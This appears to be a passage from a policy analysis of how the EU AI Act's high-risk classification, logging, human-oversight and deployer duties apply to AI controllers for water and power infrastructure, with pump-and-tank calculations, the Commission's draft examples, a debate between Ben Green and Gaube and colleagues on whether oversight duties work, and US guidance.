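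The language model that proposes when to run the pumps for the town's water tank is meant to save electricity, so it counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people or property. If the model crashed with the pumps off and nothing else could start them, the town would run out of water, and the model would probably qualify. If a separate switch starts the pumps whenever the tank falls to 30%, the utility can argue that a crash endangers nobody, although the switch would still leave too little water to fight the warehouse fire.

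The second route depends on what happens when a system fails. A pump scheduler that slowly cracks pipes, as in Bochman's scenario, is working as its owner specified, so the damage may not count as a failure. The scheduler could still qualify if a real malfunction, such as stopping every pump at once, would endanger people. A court might also read "failure" broadly enough to include a bad objective, but a utility that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties could reasonably argue against this.

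The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples that accompanies the draft guidelines, shows where the Commission would draw the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the lights |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking water network | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
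| Predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Forecasting demand for electricity |
| Detecting anomalies on a grid to support decisions about stability or shutdown | Warning a grid control centre of a coming outage |

The two examples in the last row are hard to tell apart. The Commission excludes the outage warning because it is one precaution among several and a wrong warning would not itself cause an outage. That reasoning covers false alarms but not failures to warn, which matter if operators have come to rely on the warnings.

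Another excluded example is an AI that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, perhaps every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but sees no direct link to harm. Article 6(1b) doesn't contain the word "direct", so a court could disagree. A tool like GridOptions, which recommends switching actions to operators, resembles both included and excluded examples in the table.

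According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, the European Commission's position is that an AI system can be high-risk even if a human is involved. Yet several of the Commission's examples of grid systems that are not high-risk mention that a person supervises the system or checks its output.

If a scheduler falls outside the oversight rules, its users still have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

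### What providers and operators must do

The Act places some duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A utility that builds its own system is usually both.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and monitor how it operates. The Act gives a detailed list of minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a result. Article 12 does not expressly require the logs of a water or power system to record who approved a proposal, how long they took or what reasons the AI gave.

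*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with the Article when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. This seems right as engineering advice but is more debatable as a reading of the law, since Article 12 requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

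*Article 14* in the European Commission's text requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to reduce risks that emerge when a system is "used in accordance with its intended purpose" or misused in foreseeable ways. The duty of oversight therefore includes harm that a high-risk system causes while behaving as specified. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both.

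Overseers must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The provider has to make these possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves it considerable freedom.

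*Article 26* of the European Commission's text requires operators, as deployers, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, where they control the logs, keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The six-month minimum is short for damage that builds up slowly. In the earlier calculation, a pipe broke after 1.7 years of frequent surges, so six months of logs would have covered less than a third of the damage.

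Article 26(5) deals most directly with a bad specification. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities, even if nothing has malfunctioned. An engineer who noticed that a pump scheduler classed as high-risk left no water for fighting fires would therefore have a legal ground for stopping it, although it was meeting every limit. This safeguard depends on someone noticing the danger, and the Act requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the same instructions that may have left the danger out.

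### Dates, guidelines and standards

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those for infrastructure and emergency calls. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a supplier has sold even one unit by then, it can go on selling identical units under the old rules. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may cover some municipal utilities. Control systems often last for decades, as the Maeslant barrier's has, so a private utility that installs an AI controller in 2027 could run it for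 many years without having to meet Article 14. It may also be hard to tell when repeated retraining amounts to a significant change in a model's design.

Official guidance was still incomplete in late 2026. The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, two months before the EU adopted the new definition of a safety component. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of the year as the target for a final version. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines will not be binding, even once final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 12, 14 and 26.

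Technical standards are late too, which is one reason the European Union gave for extending the deadlines. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, each provider has to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means. This matters more because providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. The new deadlines apply whether or not the standards are ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

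It is unclear how anyone would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes overriding decisions when necessary among the things expected of overseers under Article 14. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that staff have attended a course, but it would take an experiment to find out whether staff would press the button in time and only when they should.

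### Article 14 and the five conditions

Articles 14 and 26 together address parts of all five conditions for a correction except time:

| Condition | What the articles require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that shows the harm | Overseers can monitor the system and detect anomalies | Whether the display shows things the objective ignores |
| A standard other than the specification | Oversight aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights | How much risk is too much in a particular case |
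| Enough time | No explicit requirement | Response times and the number of staff |
| Authority | Deployers choose overseers with the necessary authority | Whether they may depart from operating rules |
| A working override and a safe state | Overseers can override the system or halt it in a safe state | What the safe state is and how the service continues |

The second row is a strength because an operator who thinks a system is harming people can point to a legal aim that overrides the system's objective. The legal aim is less useful for mainly financial harms, such as pumps wearing out early.

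Article 14 has a more serious gap on time. It requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it is in use, but does not say how this applies to jobs too fast for a person to follow. It probably allows engineers to set limits in advance and review the results later, because it also says that oversight must suit the system's autonomy and context. A literal reading might rule out AI for any such job, including switching reactors as Spain's grid began to collapse. That would be strange, because people were too slow to do it by hand.

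Neither article sets a ratio of overseers to machines. A utility could assign one person to oversee 40 pumping stations, and if a single event affected them all, that person could face a queue of approval requests like Waymo's. A regulator or court would then have to decide whether that person had the "necessary support".

Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers authority but leaves it free to organise its own staff. It does not explicitly allow an overseer to set aside an operating manual, spend money or interrupt a supply without asking a manager. Neither article protects an overseer who overrides a system in good faith and turns out to be wrong. The engineers at Wivenhoe had the authority to operate the gates but still faced years of investigations into how they used it.

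### Why a stop button can be dangerous

Stopping a machine tool usually makes it safe, but households keep using water after a water network's controller is stopped, so the effect of stopping it depends on what the pumps do next.

Suppose the operator stops the pump model at 21:00, when the tank holds 380 cubic metres. Households use about 1.4 cubic metres a minute on an ordinary evening, and households and hydrants together use 10 in a fire. The pumps deliver 6 when they are on.

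| Effect of the stop | Ordinary evening | Fire starts at 21:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps switch off | Tank runs dry in about 4½ hours | Tank runs dry in 38 minutes |
| Pumps stay on | Tank overflows in about 2¼ hours | Tank runs dry in 95 minutes |
| The old 30% rule takes over | Pumps start after about an hour | Tank runs dry in 83 minutes |

In a fire, leaving the pumps on is best, and the tank runs dry 12 minutes sooner under the old rule. On an ordinary evening the old rule is best, because leaving the pumps on means someone has to come back and switch them off. None of the three options gives the fire crew the 120 minutes it needs, so by 21:00 no stop button can fully correct the schedule.

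Freezing the controls can also be harmful, as in Leveson's chemical reactor example. A state that is safe for one machine may be unsafe for the system around it, as when Spanish power plants disconnected to protect themselves and Waymo's cars stopped in the road to wait for approval.

Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, but if the service must continue, engineers also need something to take over, such as a simpler controller or people who still know how to run the plant by hand. This need is more pressing because Article 26(5) requires a dangerous system to be suspended, and the suspension could last for weeks while the provider fixes the fault. A utility that has removed its old controller, and whose operators haven't run the pumps by hand for years, may have to choose between breaking the law and cutting off the water.

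### Do oversight duties make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws like this can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, allowing agencies to adopt flawed systems on the grounds that a person is watching, and allowing vendors and agencies to blame that person when something goes wrong.

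Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, where people may take years to learn that a decision was wrong, or never learn it. Infrastructure operators sometimes get quicker feedback. The worker who saw water coming over the wall at Taum Sauk in September 2005 could tell that the pumping had gone too far without understanding the control program. Green's first step is therefore weaker for obvious physical harms than for subtle ones. His second step applies quite well to the Commission's draft examples, where the presence of an operator helps to justify leaving an AI tool out of the high-risk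 category.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism, and agree that effective oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations. They respond by defining oversight as effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. This definition makes failure visible, because appointing someone to watch a screen is not enough to satisfy it. An organisation has to assign the role deliberately, train the people who fill it, and give them suitable tools, time and clear responsibilities.

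They also distinguish between three levels of ambition. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Detecting errors is harder, because the person has to recognise a bad output while the AI keeps running normally. The most demanding aim is for the person and the AI together to perform better than either would alone. A system that causes harm while behaving as specified needs at least the second level, because it will give no signal that a person should take over.

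Their most useful proposal for infrastructure is to divide oversight into three layers. One group watches individual decisions in real time and can override them. A second reviews performance over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. A third enforces legal and contractual duties. This helps with problems that no operator could correct in the moment, such as the voltage collapse in Spain, because an engineer in the second group can change automatic settings after reviewing a near miss.

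Green and his critics both want evidence that oversight reduces harm, and they differ mainly over what should happen when there is none. Green says the agency should not adopt the system. Gaube and colleagues leave open the question of what to do when oversight is impossible or infeasible. The AI Act falls between these positions. It requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but Article 14 doesn't require a trial with real operators before a system goes into service. For infrastructure, Green's rule seems the better default when an error could kill people and can't be reversed, but it would be excessive for a tool that only suggests tomorrow's maintenance rota.

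### Guidance and state law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14 for infrastructure. The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is voluntary, but in some ways it is more practical than the European law. It advises operators to decide whether they need AI before installing it, and to build oversight and failsafes into the equipment. It also advises on returning control to a system without AI, which the Act's stop-button provision does not cover. The guidance covers AI in industrial control generally, so it applies to a pump optimiser even if the optimiser has no safety function.

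Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly limits the state's power to restrict private use of computing, but it also covers critical infrastructure that certain AI systems control wholly or partly. After deploying such a system, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. By then, adding a missing sensor or a fallback controller is likely to cost more than it would have at the design stage.
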